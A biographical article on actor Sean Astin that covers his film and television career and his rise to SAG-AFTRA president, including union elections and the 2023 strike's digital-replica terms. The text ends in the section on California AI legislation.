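# Sean Astin: from child actor to president of SAG-AFTRA

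## Child actor, student and first-time director, 1981 to 2000

Sean Astin (born February 25, 1971, in Santa Monica, California) is an American actor and, since his election in September 2025, the president of SAG-AFTRA. Most people know him as Mikey in *The Goonies*, the title character of *Rudy*, Samwise Gamgee in *The Lord of the Rings* or Bob Newby in *Stranger Things*. SAG-AFTRA is the American union of screen performers and media professionals, formed in 2012 when the Screen Actors Guild (SAG) merged with the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists (AFTRA). It has about 160,000 members, according to the Associated Press' *Sean Astin, who starred in ‘Lord of the Rings’ and ‘Rudy,’ is elected as SAG-AFTRA’s new president* (2025). They include broadcast journalists, dancers, DJs and recording artists as well as actors. The union bargains over their pay and conditions. In film,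 scripted television and streaming, it does so with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents hundreds of production companies and negotiates nearly sixty agreements with the industry's unions.

The president of SAG-AFTRA has less power than the title suggests. According to the union's 2017 governance guide, the National Board controls its affairs, funds and property. The board, which then had 10 national officers and 70 other members, approves contracts, sending them to a vote of the members where necessary. It also hires the national executive director, who runs the staff and is the chief negotiator. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland holds that paid post. The president chairs the board and the biennial convention, carries out their decisions and speaks for the union in public. The boards of the 25 locals, or regional branches, run their own affairs but, under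 SAG-AFTRA's constitution for the Dallas-Fort Worth local, can't make rules that conflict with the national ones. Members elect the president and the secretary-treasurer directly for two-year terms, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Calling All Candidates* (2025), while convention delegates choose the executive vice president and seven other vice presidents.

### Patty Duke and the Screen Actors Guild

Astin's parents were both actors. John Astin played Gomez in the 1960s television series *The Addams Family*. Patty Duke won an Oscar at 16 for playing Helen Keller in *The Miracle Worker*, and from 1985 to 1988 she was president of the Screen Actors Guild. Sean was 14 to 17 during her presidency and was working under the guild's contracts.

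Duke won the post in 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Patty Duke Resigns SAG Presidency* describes the election as "hotly contested" between a liberal group led by the actor Ed Asner and a conservative group backed by Charlton Heston. Duke was Asner's candidate, but in office she worked to calm the quarrel. In 1986 she led the guild through a tense negotiation over a major contract. The union voted to authorize a strike but didn't need one.

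She did lead two other strikes, six weeks in animation and three weeks in commercials, according to SAG-AFTRA's (2016) obituary. It also credits her with overseeing the creation of the SAG Foundation and of a low-budget film agreement, which offered incentives to productions that hired women, minorities, older people and disabled performers. Members' residuals, the payments performers receive for the reuse of their work, passed a billion dollars during her presidency. A union's obituary of its own former president is bound to be generous. According to the Los Angeles Times, Duke had meant to serve a single term, because guild politics were a drain on her acting career and she had done most of what she set out to do. She instead won a second two-year term in November 1987, but resigned within the year because she wanted to produce a television film of her autobiography, *Call Me Anna*, and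 guild rules barred officers from holding any production interest.

Astin has traced his idea of the union president's job to those years. In Celluloid Junkie's *SAG-AFTRA Members Elect Sean Astin President and Michelle Hurd Secretary-Treasurer*, a reprint of the union's 2025 announcement, he calls himself the union's first second-generation president and says Duke "modeled for me the awesome responsibility of caring for every member".

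### From an Afterschool Special to *The Goonies*

Astin's first role was opposite his mother in *Please Don't Hit Me, Mom*, an hour-long drama directed by Gwen Arner that ABC showed on September 20, 1981, as one of its Afterschool Specials. A teenage babysitter named Nancy discovers that the eight-year-old boy in her care is being abused. Astin played the boy and Duke the mother who hits him. Most of the plot, according to the film channel Turner Classic Movies (TCM's *Please Don't Hit Me, Mom*), concerns Nancy's efforts to make the mother see that she is an abuser without losing the friendship of the boy's older brother. Astin was nine when he played the part, according to TCM's *Sean Astin*, and his union membership dates from 1981, according to his official biography, SAG-AFTRA's *Sean Astin*.

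When Duke was a child actor, her managers controlled every part of her life, gave her alcohol and prescription drugs from the age of 13, and left her with almost none of her earnings, in violation of the Coogan Law, which protects child performers. Her son had a much gentler start. Gizmodo's *Sean Astin’s Audition for The Goonies Is Predictably Adorable* lists only two small television films before he landed the lead in *The Goonies* at 13.

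That film was *The Goonies* (1985), which Richard Donner directed from a story by Steven Spielberg, who was also its executive producer. A group of friends on the Oregon coast look for pirate treasure, hoping to save their neighborhood from a developer. Mikey is the one who believes in the treasure map, and he has to persuade the others to follow it. The part needed a boy who could deliver long, earnest speeches about pirates convincingly, in a cast full of children with funnier lines, including Corey Feldman, Jeff Cohen and Ke Huy Quan. The eight-minute audition tape that Astin later posted on Instagram shows a scene of this kind, in which Mikey explains himself and his friends.

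John Astin coached his son for the *Goonies* audition. In ReMIND Magazine's *The Life-Changing Advice Sean Astin Got From Dad John Astin*, Sean recalls going over the material at his father's condo, where John repeatedly told him to "stop acting your idea of what this boy is supposed to be." CinemaBlend's *That Time Steven Spielberg Walked Out Of Sean Astin's Goonies Audition* retells the story of the audition, which took place in front of Spielberg. Sean arrived very nervous, a remark from Spielberg's assistant made him more so, and Spielberg left the room at one point, but Sean got the part.

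*The Goonies* was a hit in 1985, but its lasting popularity has mattered more to Astin's career. Thirty years later he was still giving interviews about it. In *Goonies Never Say Die!*, he told Holmstrom (2015) that the 1980s were a golden era for a certain kind of fantasy film, one with room for both adventure and youth, and that people who hear the first few bars of the soundtrack are "instantly in 1985". Holmstrom remarked that the film "somehow still has a cult following", but Fronteras Desk's *Sean Astin is in Arizona to screen 'The Goonies'* points to a wider audience that now spans generations. Nostalgia can explain the film's appeal to viewers who were children in 1985, while younger viewers probably just enjoy the plot, in which children follow a map without any help from adults.

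### Teenage and young adult parts

According to Gizmodo, Astin became "an instant star" with *The Goonies*, but the work that followed looks more ordinary. He made a Disney television film, *The B.R.A.T. Patrol*, then the comedy *Like Father Like Son* and the wilderness drama *White Water Summer*, with Kevin Bacon (both 1987). In 1989 he had a supporting part in *The War of the Roses*, a black comedy about a divorce. He played a crew member in *Memphis Belle* (1990), which is based on the true story of a B-17 bomber that completed 25 raids in the Second World War.

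Child actors often stop getting work at about this age, but Astin kept working, partly by taking roles that had little in common with Mikey or with each other. In *Toy Soldiers* (1991) he played the lead, Billy Tepper, the ringleader of a group of schoolboy troublemakers who fight back when terrorists take over their campus. In the independent drama *Where the Day Takes You*, with Dermot Mulroney and Will Smith, he played Greg, a runaway whom UCLA Alumni's *Sean Astin ’97* (2015) describes as an "anguished, homeless drug addict". In the teen comedy *Encino Man* (1992), with Brendan Fraser and Pauly Shore, he played Dave Morgan, a tense high school misfit who finds a caveman frozen in a block of ice while digging a swimming pool. Sean Astin's website notes that Ke Huy Quan from *The Goonies* also appears in *Encino Man*.

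The A.V. Club's *Even after Lord Of The Rings, Sean Astin still isn't nerdy enough* compares his path from precocious kids to troubled teens with Duke's, but gives him his own niche as "the unexpected hero". Mikey and Billy Tepper both fit that label, which his next role firmly established.

### *Rudy*

*Rudy* (1993) is a biographical film about Daniel "Rudy" Ruettiger, who wanted to play football for the University of Notre Dame. He is small, his grades are poor and his family doesn't expect him to go to college. He enrolls at a two-year college near the university and applies repeatedly for a transfer until Notre Dame accepts him. He then earns a place on the practice squad, where he takes hits from better players. In the final home game of his last season, he gets onto the field for a few plays.

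Critics liked Astin in *Rudy*. Publishers Weekly's *THERE AND BACK AGAIN*, an otherwise rather harsh review of his 2004 memoir, describes him as "wowing critics" in the role. National Speakers, an agency that books Astin for talks, writes that the film "won hearts across America" and still inspires young people whenever it is on. The agency has an interest in praising the film, but its use of *Rudy* to sell him is some evidence of the film's appeal. More than a decade after the film, Astin parodied it in an episode of the sitcom *My Name Is Earl* with two of his old co-stars, Charles S. Dutton and Chelcie Ross, which suggests that audiences still remembered it.

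*Rudy* must have lasted partly because its victory is so small. Most sports films end with a championship, but this one ends with a substitute playing for a few seconds that make no difference to the result. Viewers don't need to care about football or have any talent to see the point. Astin also had to follow the advice his father had given him at 13, because a performance that pushed for sympathy would have ruined the film.

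### Los Angeles Valley College and UCLA

Like Ruettiger, Astin went to a two-year college before university. After attending Crossroads, a private school in Santa Monica with a strong arts program, and taking master classes with Stella Adler, one of the best-known acting teachers in the country, he studied at Los Angeles Valley College and then transferred to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He graduated with honors in 1997, according to *Sean Astin announced as keynote speaker at UCLA College commencement ceremonies* (Steinman, 2024) in the student newspaper, the Daily Bruin. His degree was a BA in history and English, though some accounts give the second subject as American literature and culture, the branch of English he took. His wife, Christine Astin, whom he married in 1992, also graduated from UCLA in 1997.

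He was 26 by then, several years older than most new graduates, and had kept acting while he studied. He played the title role in *Harrison Bergeron*, a 1995 television film of Kurt Vonnegut's short story, and appeared in the Gulf War drama *Courage Under Fire* in 1996. In 1995 he also became a civilian aide to the Secretary of the Army, a post he held for ten years, according to his website.

UCLA invited him back in June 2024 to give the keynote address at all three of its College commencement ceremonies. He told the university beforehand that graduating had been "an incredibly proud moment in my life". A third of the graduating class had begun at a community college, as he had, according to UCLA's *‘You have earned today’* (2024). Students had spent the spring protesting over the war in Gaza, and chants interrupted one of the ceremonies. The chancellor, who had been criticized for his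 administration's handling of the protests, stayed off the stage. Astin told the audience that the administration had been "too far out of touch with our students", and with its faculty, researchers, unions and neighbors, and that he was proud to see activism on campus, according to Patel's *UCLA College celebrates graduates amid protest at commencement ceremony* (2024).

### *Kangaroo Court*

Three years before they graduated, Sean and Christine Astin made a 29-minute film, *Kangaroo Court* (1994). Sean directed it, and they produced it together through Lava Entertainment, the company he founded. In TCM's synopsis, a gang takes a white police officer hostage in revenge for the killing of a young boy and forces a Black city attorney to defend the officer. UCLA Alumni says the film is about the disenfranchisement of African Americans in inner cities. The setup suits a short film because the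 attorney has to argue for due process to people who have good reason to think they never get it.

The film earned the couple an Academy Award nomination for best live action short. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *The 67th Academy Awards* lists Sean and Christine Astin as the nominees at the ceremony on March 27, 1995, for films released in 1994. Publishers Weekly wrongly gives the year of the nomination as 1991, and other accounts give 1994, the year of the film. The Astins lost to two films that tied for the award, *Trevor*, by Peggy Rajski and Randy Stone, and *Franz Kafka's It's a Wonderful Life*, by Ruth Kenley-Letts and the actor Peter Capaldi.

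CinemaBlend's *The Story Behind Sean Astin And His Dad Both Getting Nominated* reports that *Prelude*, a short comedy that Sean's father, John Astin, wrote, directed, produced and starred in, was nominated in the same category for 1968. It lost to a film about Robert Kennedy that John considered a documentary. Neither man has been nominated for an acting Oscar. *Kangaroo Court* is now hard to see, and CinemaBlend looked for a copy but could not find one.

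### The late 1990s

After his Oscar nomination at 23, Astin directed again, in television and in a second short film, but never full time. As an actor, he spent the rest of the decade in smaller parts or smaller films. Warren Beatty cast him in a small part in the political satire *Bulworth* (1998). His larger roles were in independent films such as *The Low Life*, which won him a best actor prize at the Fort Lauderdale Film Festival, and *Kimberly* and *Deterrence*, which UCLA Alumni describes as having "connected with smaller audiences".

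Astin was frank about this period in his memoir, *There and Back Again*, which he wrote with Joe Layden. According to the Rambles reviewer, the first half covers *The Goonies*, *Encino Man*, *Rudy*, his ambitions as a filmmaker and how actors' deals get made, before the book reaches *The Lord of the Rings*. Astin calls himself an "artist-industrialist". The Publishers Weekly reviewer thought he exaggerated his own standing. In the publisher's description, carried by the bookseller Powell's, his career was "at a low point" and good roles were hard to come by. That may overstate his difficulties, since a comeback story helps sell the book and he was still working regularly. But when his agent called about the part of Samwise Gamgee, six years had passed since *Rudy*, and no studio had given him another lead like it.

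## The Lord of the Rings and the work that followed, 2001 to 2026

### Samwise Gamgee

In J. R. R. Tolkien's fantasy novel *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo Baggins, one of a small, home-loving people called hobbits, has to carry an evil ring to the volcano where he can destroy it. His gardener, Samwise "Sam" Gamgee, goes with him. Astin had not read the book when Peter Jackson, a New Zealand director then known mostly for horror films, began casting a three-film adaptation. In his memoir, Astin recalls that his agent wanted him to have a flawless English accent within days, and that he went straight out to buy a copy of the novel. He got the part of Sam, opposite Elijah Wood as Frodo.

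Jackson shot the three films together in New Zealand. The main shoot lasted about fourteen months, from October 1999 to December 2000. According to the publisher's description of his memoir at Powell's, Astin spent eighteen months in the country, which presumably includes the preparation. In National Catholic Register's *Making Films and Friends*, Astin counts three later rounds of pick-ups, the extra scenes that directors shoot once editing has begun, and calls the job "more of a marathon than wind sprints". He had put on weight to play Sam and became "really skinny" afterward, so he had to regain some of it for each round.

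Astin spent much of his time on set waiting. Pavement Magazine's *Interview with Sean Astin* (2000) describes him in his trailer that October, with dirt on his face and hands, apologizing for his big rubber feet. He had a laptop, a tray of sushi and a book by the film historian Kevin Brownlow, and had just turned off Orson Welles's *Othello*. Two months later, the US Supreme Court decided *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the presidential election. Astin says in Roll Call's *For Sean Astin, it’s see and be seen … on C-SPAN* (2026) that he printed out the ruling, which he recalls was about 64 pages, and read all of it on set in costume. While he was filming a scene in which he waded into a lake after Frodo's boat, a piece of glass went through one of the rubber feet and into his own foot.

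Sam has relatively little to do in *The Fellowship of the Ring* (2001), where he is one of nine travelers. In *The Two Towers* (2002), he travels with only Frodo and Gollum, the ring's former owner, and gives a long speech near the end about why people in the old stories kept going. In *The Return of the King* (2003), Gollum turns Frodo against Sam, and Frodo sends him home. Sam comes back, fights off a giant spider, rescues Frodo from a tower full of orcs and carries him up the volcano. The trilogy ends at Sam's front door, where his wife and children are waiting. Astin's daughter Alexandra plays the elder child.

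The quarrel that sends Sam home isn't in the book, and it makes his return more impressive. According to *An Interview with Sean Astin (Sam Gamgee)* (Watson, 2026), which presents a recording from a December 2003 press day, Astin thought the film's Sam was more heroic than Tolkien's. He had struggled to make Sam strong on screen and still a faithful servant. He also trained in sword fighting with a veteran of the *Star Wars* films, but that work didn't make the final cut.

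Fans have long argued that Sam is the hero of the whole story, since Frodo would never have reached the volcano without him. Astin rejected the idea in another interview from that month, for Seattle Pacific University, which SlashFilm's *Sean Astin Doesn't Agree With Fans* revisits. The fans have some support from Tolkien, who once called Sam the "chief hero" in a letter. But Astin's view probably helped his performance. Sam never behaves as if the story were about him, and an actor competing with Wood for the lead would have had trouble playing that.

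On the eve of the third film's Wellington premiere, Astin was thoroughly tired of waiting for it. He told Aronson of the New Zealand Herald that he had been building up to "five years' worth of mental concentration on this moment", and compared himself to a kid waiting for the high school prom.

### Awards and a speech about the union

Fox News wrote that Astin's career had "fallen to the back burner" before the trilogy. It reported that critics were pointing to Sam's larger storyline in the third film, and it called Astin "the biggest sidekick since Ed McMahon". McMahon sat next to Johnny Carson on *The Tonight Show* for thirty years.

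On February 18, 2004, the Visual Effects Society gave Astin its award for best performance by an actor in an effects film, for *The Return of the King*. The society's *2nd Annual VES Awards* lists only one other nominee, Ludivine Sagnier, who played Tinker Bell in *Peter Pan*. The category suited Astin because he had spent much of the film acting with a spider that wasn't there and with Andy Serkis, whom animators later replaced with Gollum. He also won the Saturn Award for best supporting actor, from an academy that honors science fiction, fantasy and horror. According to the animation news site AWN, the film won eight Saturns that night in May, including best actor for Wood. Lists of Astin's prizes usually include three more for supporting actor, from critics' groups in Las Vegas, Seattle and Utah.

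On February 29, *The Return of the King* won all eleven Oscars for which it was nominated, but neither Astin nor anyone else in the cast received a nomination. Tim Robbins won the supporting actor award for *Mystic River*, according to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *The 76th Academy Awards*.

The Screen Actors Guild, Astin's own union, did honor the actors, giving the whole cast its award for best film ensemble a week before the Oscars. Other performers vote on the award. According to Actor Awards' *10th Annual Screen Actors Guild Awards*, the company was accepting for "a trilogy shot as a single production". Wood, Viggo Mortensen and Orlando Bloom were absent, so Astin was one of those who spoke. A castmate joked "here comes the next president of the United States" as he came forward.

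Astin used his turn to talk about labor. He reminded the audience that his mother had been president of the union, said he was worried about the labor movement, and asked the powerful actors in the room to pay attention to the guild "when it's not the awards show", according to the transcript in Actor Awards' *Nominees & Winners*. He also agreed with Robbins, who had urged the audience that night to bring productions back to America. This was awkward to say while accepting a prize for three films made in New Zealand. Later, as union president, he told Roll Call that New Zealand, "where we did Lord of the Rings", was one of the places that draw film jobs away from American performers.

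### What the trilogy paid

Astin earned far less from the films than their success suggests. The Daily Beast's *‘Lord of the Rings’ Star Reveals Secret Struggle* gives his own figure of $75,000 a film, or roughly $250,000 in all, for a trilogy that took $2.9 billion worldwide. Wood has explained that the fees were low because Jackson was making all three films at once, so the actors signed for all three before anyone knew whether the first would succeed. An actor in an ordinary series can ask for more after a hit, but by the time *The Fellowship of the Ring* came out, Astin had already done most of the work on the other two.

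In July 2026, Astin told the Guardian that he had to sell his house "because I negotiated such a small amount on the trilogy" (Bryant, 2026, *Sean Astin Says He Made So Little Money on 'LOTR'*). His mortgage was also part of the reason. In a 2017 radio interview summarized by the technology site tbreak, Astin said he had already bought a house with a mortgage that required $250,000 a year when he was offered $250,000 for a year and a half. That is about $167,000 a year before tax and agents' commissions. Plenty of actors would have been glad of that pay, but it couldn't cover his house. Astin blames the deal he made rather than the studio, and he told the Guardian that he is now "very comfortable financially".

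### *There and Back Again*

Astin published his memoir in 2004, less than a year after the last film opened. He took its title from the memoirs of Bilbo Baggins, Frodo's older cousin. Much of the book concerns the shoot. PopMatters' reviewer calls Astin "never satisfied" and complains that he "grumbles incessantly" about the long hours, the size of his part, the loss of a makeup artist he valued and Jackson's lack of interest in his filmmaking suggestions.

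Publishers Weekly noticed the same bluntness but thought it was the book's strength. Its reviewer called the memoir "a brutally frank, hard-hitting portrait of the film business", but warned that Astin often gives offense. Some of his colleagues took offense; according to TV Guide's *Sean Astin Dishes LOTR*, he had shared opinions that "his costars are unhappy about".

Both reviewers have a point. An actor who gives his director notes on how to make the film is bound to be a nuisance, and Astin knew he was lucky to be there. But by 1999 he had directed an Oscar-nominated film, and he now had nothing to direct while working on one of the largest film productions in the world. That makes the complaint about Jackson easier to understand. The memoir also shows how a long shoot affects an ambitious person's temper, while actors' memoirs of famous films tend to dwell on friendship and gratitude.

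He also saw the risk of being typecast as Sam. In an interview that maegwen (2003) flagged on the fan site TheOneRing.net, the Guardian's Victoria Barrett called Sam "the great unsung hero" of the story and reported that Astin was "planning a life outside Middle Earth". His first big studio film afterward, *50 First Dates* (2004), gave him a very different part. He played Drew Barrymore's brother, a lisping bodybuilder on steroids. But he was back in New Zealand that same year to play the poet Linus in the NBC miniseries *Hercules*.

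### Directing

While back in New Zealand for the trilogy, Astin persuaded members of the cast and crew to help him make *The Long and Short of It*, a short film set on a street in Wellington. Andrew Lesnie, the trilogy's cinematographer, acted in it, and Jackson played a bus driver. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2003 and came out on the DVD of *The Two Towers*, with a documentary about how he made it. The DVD brought it to a wider audience than most short films, including *Kangaroo Court*, which are rarely seen after their festival screenings.

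A few weeks after Sundance, the WB network showed an episode of *Angel* that he had directed. The series, a spin-off of *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, is about a vampire whose soul gives him a conscience. In "Soulless", his friends have removed the soul so that they can question his evil former self, Angelus, who knows something about a monster they are hunting. They lock him in a cage, and he taunts them one at a time about whatever will hurt most. The story depends much more on faces and timing than on stunts, so it suited a director who was also an actor.

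In 2008 Sean and Christine Astin bought the film rights to *Number the Stars*, Lois Lowry's novel about a Danish girl whose family helps her Jewish best friend escape the Nazis. The book won the Newbery Medal, the main American prize for children's literature, and many schools teach it. The Astins wrote a screenplay and planned to direct and produce the film themselves. They were still working on it in 2010, but no film has appeared. A period drama with children in the leads is hard to finance, and they had never made a feature. Astin has since worked almost entirely as an actor.

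### Television, voice work and Broadway

His best television part in the years after the trilogy was in *24*, a thriller in which each season covers a single day in a counterterrorism unit. In ten episodes of the fifth season (2006) he played Lynn McGill, an official from headquarters who takes over the unit and irritates everyone in it. McGill loses his key card and is too embarrassed to report it, which lets a terrorist into the building with nerve gas. He then gives his life to save the colleagues still inside. Astin was convincing both as a petty bureaucrat and as the brave man McGill becomes within a few hours of story time.

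Voice work gave him steadier employment than film, where an actor may go months between jobs. He narrated the American version of *Meerkat Manor*, an Animal Planet series that followed families of wild meerkats in the Kalahari as if they were characters in a soap opera. He also voiced two cartoon characters who don't sound much like Sam. From 2009 to 2012 he played the title character in *Special Agent Oso*, a Disney series in which a clumsy stuffed bear helps young children with everyday tasks. He then played Raphael, the bad-tempered one of the four heroes, in Nickelodeon's *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*, which ran for 124 episodes between 2012 and 2017.

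Astin made his Broadway debut at 53, playing Santa Claus in a revival of *Elf the Musical* at the Marquis Theatre in the winter of 2024–25. The show is adapted from the 2003 film about a man who grows up at the North Pole believing he is an elf. Santa isn't the lead, but he introduces the story, and a familiar, friendly actor was useful in that role.

### Bob Newby in *Stranger Things*

*Stranger Things* made Astin familiar to a generation born after *Rudy*. The Netflix series, created by the brothers Matt and Ross Duffer, is about children in a small Indiana town in the 1980s who face monsters from another dimension. It draws heavily on *The Goonies*. In the second season (2017), Astin plays Bob Newby, the manager of the local RadioShack electronics store. Bob is dating Joyce Byers (Winona Ryder), whose son Will barely survived the first season. He is kind, fond of puzzles and slightly embarrassing,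 and he doesn't know what happened to the family.

The Duffers had planned a much smaller part for Astin. In their original outline, Will, controlled by a monster, kills Bob early in the season. They liked Astin's performance, so they kept Bob alive until the eighth of the nine episodes and gave him more to do. Bob realizes that Will's frantic drawings fit together into a map of the town, and he asks whether there is pirate treasure at the X, a joking reference to Astin's role as Mikey in The Goonies. Later, when the power fails in a laboratory full of monsters, he is the only one there who knows enough about computers to unlock the doors. He gets the others out but is killed just before he can escape.

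The extra episodes gave viewers time to get to know Bob. An early death would mainly have shown how dangerous Will had become. By the eighth episode, viewers had probably stopped suspecting Bob of anything, and many were upset when he died. He is another of Astin's unexpected heroes, but he is middle-aged and does not get Sam's happy ending. Astin returned briefly in flashbacks in the third season (2019).

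The second season's cast, including Astin, was nominated for the Screen Actors Guild's award for best ensemble in a television drama but lost to the cast of *This Is Us* in January 2018. The first season's cast had won the year before, but Astin was not part of it. The ensemble prize for *The Return of the King* is still his only one from the guild.

### Screen work since the union election

Astin has continued to act since he became president of SAG-AFTRA in September 2025. Earlier that year he had appeared in the action comedy *Love Hurts* as the boss of a hit man turned real estate agent, played by Ke Huy Quan, his friend from *The Goonies*. In 2026 he appeared in two films much smaller than those that made him famous, *Matter of Time* and *Chili Finger*. *Chili Finger* is a dark comedy with Judy Greer, John Goodman and Bryan Cranston, about a finger that turns up in a bowl of fast-food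 chili.

Astin's larger prospects are returns to old roles. Judging by its title, Associated Press' *Sean Astin’s takes on AI, Fran Drescher and a ‘Goonies’ sequel* (2026), an interview he gave at his union office in December 2025, covers a sequel to *The Goonies*. Serkis is directing a new Tolkien film, *The Lord of the Rings: The Hunt for Gollum*. According to The Daily Beast, nobody had confirmed Astin as Sam as of July 2026, but he said the old cast would "all love to connect to those characters" again. He answered "Goddam right" when asked whether he would hold out for a better deal this time.

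## Union service and the presidential election, 2021 to 2025

Astin already had some political experience when he first ran for union office. He had spent ten years as a civilian aide to the Secretary of the Army, an unpaid post that involves explaining the Army to local communities. In 2011, he managed Democrat Dan Adler's unsuccessful campaign for a congressional seat in Los Angeles County. In 2024, while on the union's National Board, Astin completed a master's degree in public administration and policy at American University in Washington, DC.

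Astin entered union politics because several friends were running for office and asked him to join them, according to Backstage's *SAG-AFTRA President Sean Astin on Negotiations, AI + Uncertain Times*. He recalls "great internal conflict" at the time, when people who understood the contracts were working hard and feeling miserable. He counts conflict resolution among his "superpowers", but he began on one side of the internal conflict, and his first campaign statement was angry.

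### MembershipFirst and Unite for Strength

Two slates, or groups of candidates who run together on a shared platform, dominated SAG-AFTRA's 2021 elections. Unite for Strength held power nationally. MembershipFirst, the opposition, was strongest in the Los Angeles local, which has nearly half of the union's members.

The candidates fought mostly about health insurance. The trustees of the SAG-AFTRA Health Plan, facing large deficits, had raised eligibility requirements on January 1, 2021, and thousands of older performers lost their coverage during the pandemic. MembershipFirst candidates put the number at anywhere from about 8,000 to almost 12,000. Sharon Stone, one of those candidates, said she had lost her insurance after 43 years in the business because she fell $13 short of qualifying. A lawsuit accused the trustees of age discrimination, which they denied, saying the changes kept the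 plan solvent.

MembershipFirst blamed the union's leaders, since the union appoints trustees and negotiates the contracts that fund the plan. In SAG-AFTRA's *Voter's Guide and Voting Instructions for the 2021 Los Angeles Local Election* (2021), the candidate Matt Kavanaugh complained that the cuts came two weeks after those leaders had promised that a new contract would keep the plans healthy. His slate wanted to bargain harder. Unite for Strength's candidates thought this was mostly bluster. Jason George wrote that streaming had destabilized the economics of the business and that data and strategy should guide negotiations, "not emotional arguments". The slates' goals were much more alike than their language suggested. Brooke Smith, who ran with Unite for Strength, wrote of pay, residuals, pensions and health care that "we all want the same things".

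Astin ran with MembershipFirst. In his statement, he praised the Los Angeles leaders for hearing out every member who had questions about the health plan. He accused the national leaders of having "pointlessly cancelled all of our Local Committee meetings" for more than a year, when the rest of the country was working on Zoom. Michelle Hurd, who became his running mate four years later, ran for the same local board on the other slate.

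Astin's slate, MembershipFirst, won 11 of the 14 open National Board seats in Los Angeles and 31 of the 41 local board seats for actors and performers, but it remained far short of a majority on the National Board. According to Deadline, Astin, a newcomer, came sixth for the National Board, third for the local board and first for convention delegate.

### The joint slate

In that year's national officers' election, Fran Drescher, the star of the sitcom *The Nanny*, won the presidency for Unite for Strength with 16,958 votes to 15,371 for Matthew Modine of MembershipFirst, according to SAG-AFTRA's (2021) official count. But Modine's running mate, Joely Fisher, became secretary-treasurer. Drescher and Fisher had just campaigned against each other's slates, and now had to run the union together with its biggest negotiation less than two years away.

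In June 2023, as that negotiation began, the two factions formed a single slate, Unity2023, led by Drescher and Fisher. In SAG-AFTRA's announcement of the election results, Fisher said that "the last thing we needed was to fight each other" while the union was fighting "the entire show business establishment". Jodi Long, the MembershipFirst president of the Los Angeles local, told voters that the joint slate was meant to secure the most power at the negotiating table.

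With both parties on one ticket, the only opposition came from independents, several of whom ran against the merger itself. Maya Gilbert-Dunbar, who challenged Drescher for the presidency, attacked "failed factions". Brent Sexton called the slate's candidates "deceivers" and wanted open, recorded meetings and roll-call votes, so that members could see how their representatives voted.

Astin ran on the joint slate. According to his statement in SAG-AFTRA's *Voter's Guide and Voting Instructions for the 2023 Los Angeles Local Election* (2023), in one term he had served on the executive, rules, and national and local public policy committees, and on the committees that negotiated with Netflix and over the TV/Theatrical contract. He had also founded and chaired two Los Angeles committees, one on mental health and one on preparing responsibly for a strike. "We have built unity where there was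 none," he wrote. He next wanted to reform the union's "antiquated and cumbersome" governance structure.

SAG-AFTRA counted the Los Angeles ballots on September 8, in the middle of the strike (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). Astin came first for the local board with 7,019 votes, or 65.62% of those who returned a ballot. Fisher came second, almost a thousand votes behind. In all the local's races, only Sheryl Lee Ralph, who ran for first vice president, got more votes than Astin. Long was re-elected president of the local with fewer votes than he did.

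Fame explains part of that result, since members could choose up to 41 names from about 80. But Modine, also well known from *Stranger Things*, had topped the same poll in 2021 and now came 25th. Astin's two years of committee work had evidently helped him. However, only 17.55% of the local's eligible members voted.

### The 2023 strike

The TV/Theatrical contract, the union's main agreement with the AMPTP, was due to expire on June 30, 2023. Members authorized a strike with almost 98% of the vote before talks started. Matt Bush, a Unity2023 candidate, claimed some credit for the timing. He wrote that he had sensed "timidness" in the union's approach and organized members to press the National Board to hold the vote.

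The dispute was partly about pay. Inflation had reduced the real value of the minimum rates. Actors in network shows earn more when a show is rerun or sold abroad, but streaming services mostly paid fixed residuals regardless of how many people watched. The union wanted a share of the money from successful streaming shows.

The other part was AI, especially digital replicas, which are computer-made imitations of a real, identifiable person's voice or likeness. A studio can scan an actor on set and use the scan in scenes the actor never performed, or it can build a replica from old footage and recordings. The union said the studios had proposed to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use the scans forever, but the AMPTP denied it.

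The strike began on July 14. Film and television writers were already on strike, so most scripted production in the United States stopped. Talks resumed in October but collapsed within days over a fee the union wanted for each streaming subscriber. The two sides reached a deal on November 8, and the strike ended after 118 days.

Drescher called the agreement "The Billion+ $ Deal! 3X the last contract!", according to The Independent's *The Goonies star in the running to replace Fran Drescher*. Most minimum rates rose by 7% at once, with further raises in the next two years. The union got a bonus for performers on the most-watched streaming shows instead of the subscriber fee.

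The contract requires studios to pay performers for digital replicas and to get their consent to a reasonably specific description of the intended use. If a studio makes a replica with the performer's help during a job, it pays for the days the performer would have needed to do the scenes in person. To use that replica in another project, the studio must get consent again and negotiate a new fee. It must also get consent and negotiate a fee for replicas made from existing material. Studios can't use replicas of background actors to avoid hiring the required minimum number of human ones.

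The contract was weaker on synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that aren't replicas of any particular real performer. A studio that planned to use one in place of a human had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, but the contract didn't ban the practice. Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who had advised the union on AI, thought this was a serious mistake. Other critics objected to the consent rules. A star can refuse to be scanned and keep the part, but an actor with two lines may reasonably suspect that the studio will hire someone who agrees to it. Some also complained that the 7% raise was well below the 11% the union had first sought. Members ratified the contract in December by 78% to 22%, with about 38% of them voting.

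Astin was one member of a large negotiating committee, and Crabtree-Ireland was the chief negotiator. The committee bargained behind closed doors, so outsiders can't attribute any particular clause to Astin. His public role is clearer. The Associated Press described him as a "fiery rally speaker" who turned Sam's speech in *The Two Towers*, about the good in the world that is worth fighting for, into a rallying cry. Speaking for one side of a bitter negotiation, he told the agency that he had been "in those rooms every single day" and had no doubt that the studios "wanted the strike". His strike-preparedness committee may have been just as useful as the speeches, because a union can hold out for four months only if its members have planned for the lost income.

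### State politics and SB 1047

After the strike, Astin continued his political work as co-chair of the Los Angeles local's government affairs and public policy committee. In July 2024 he gave the keynote address at a California Federation of Labor Unions dinner in San Diego. He thanked the other unions for their support during the strike, which had begun a year earlier, and told them that a fully unionized California was "absolutely a possibility", according to SAG-AFTRA (2024). Only about 14% of workers in the state belong to a union.

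That September, California governor Gavin Newsom was considering several AI bills. He signed two that SAG-AFTRA had championed, holding the ceremony at the union's Los Angeles headquarters. One makes a contract's digital replica terms unenforceable if they are too vague and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate them. The other requires anyone who uses a dead performer's digital replica commercially to get the estate's consent first.

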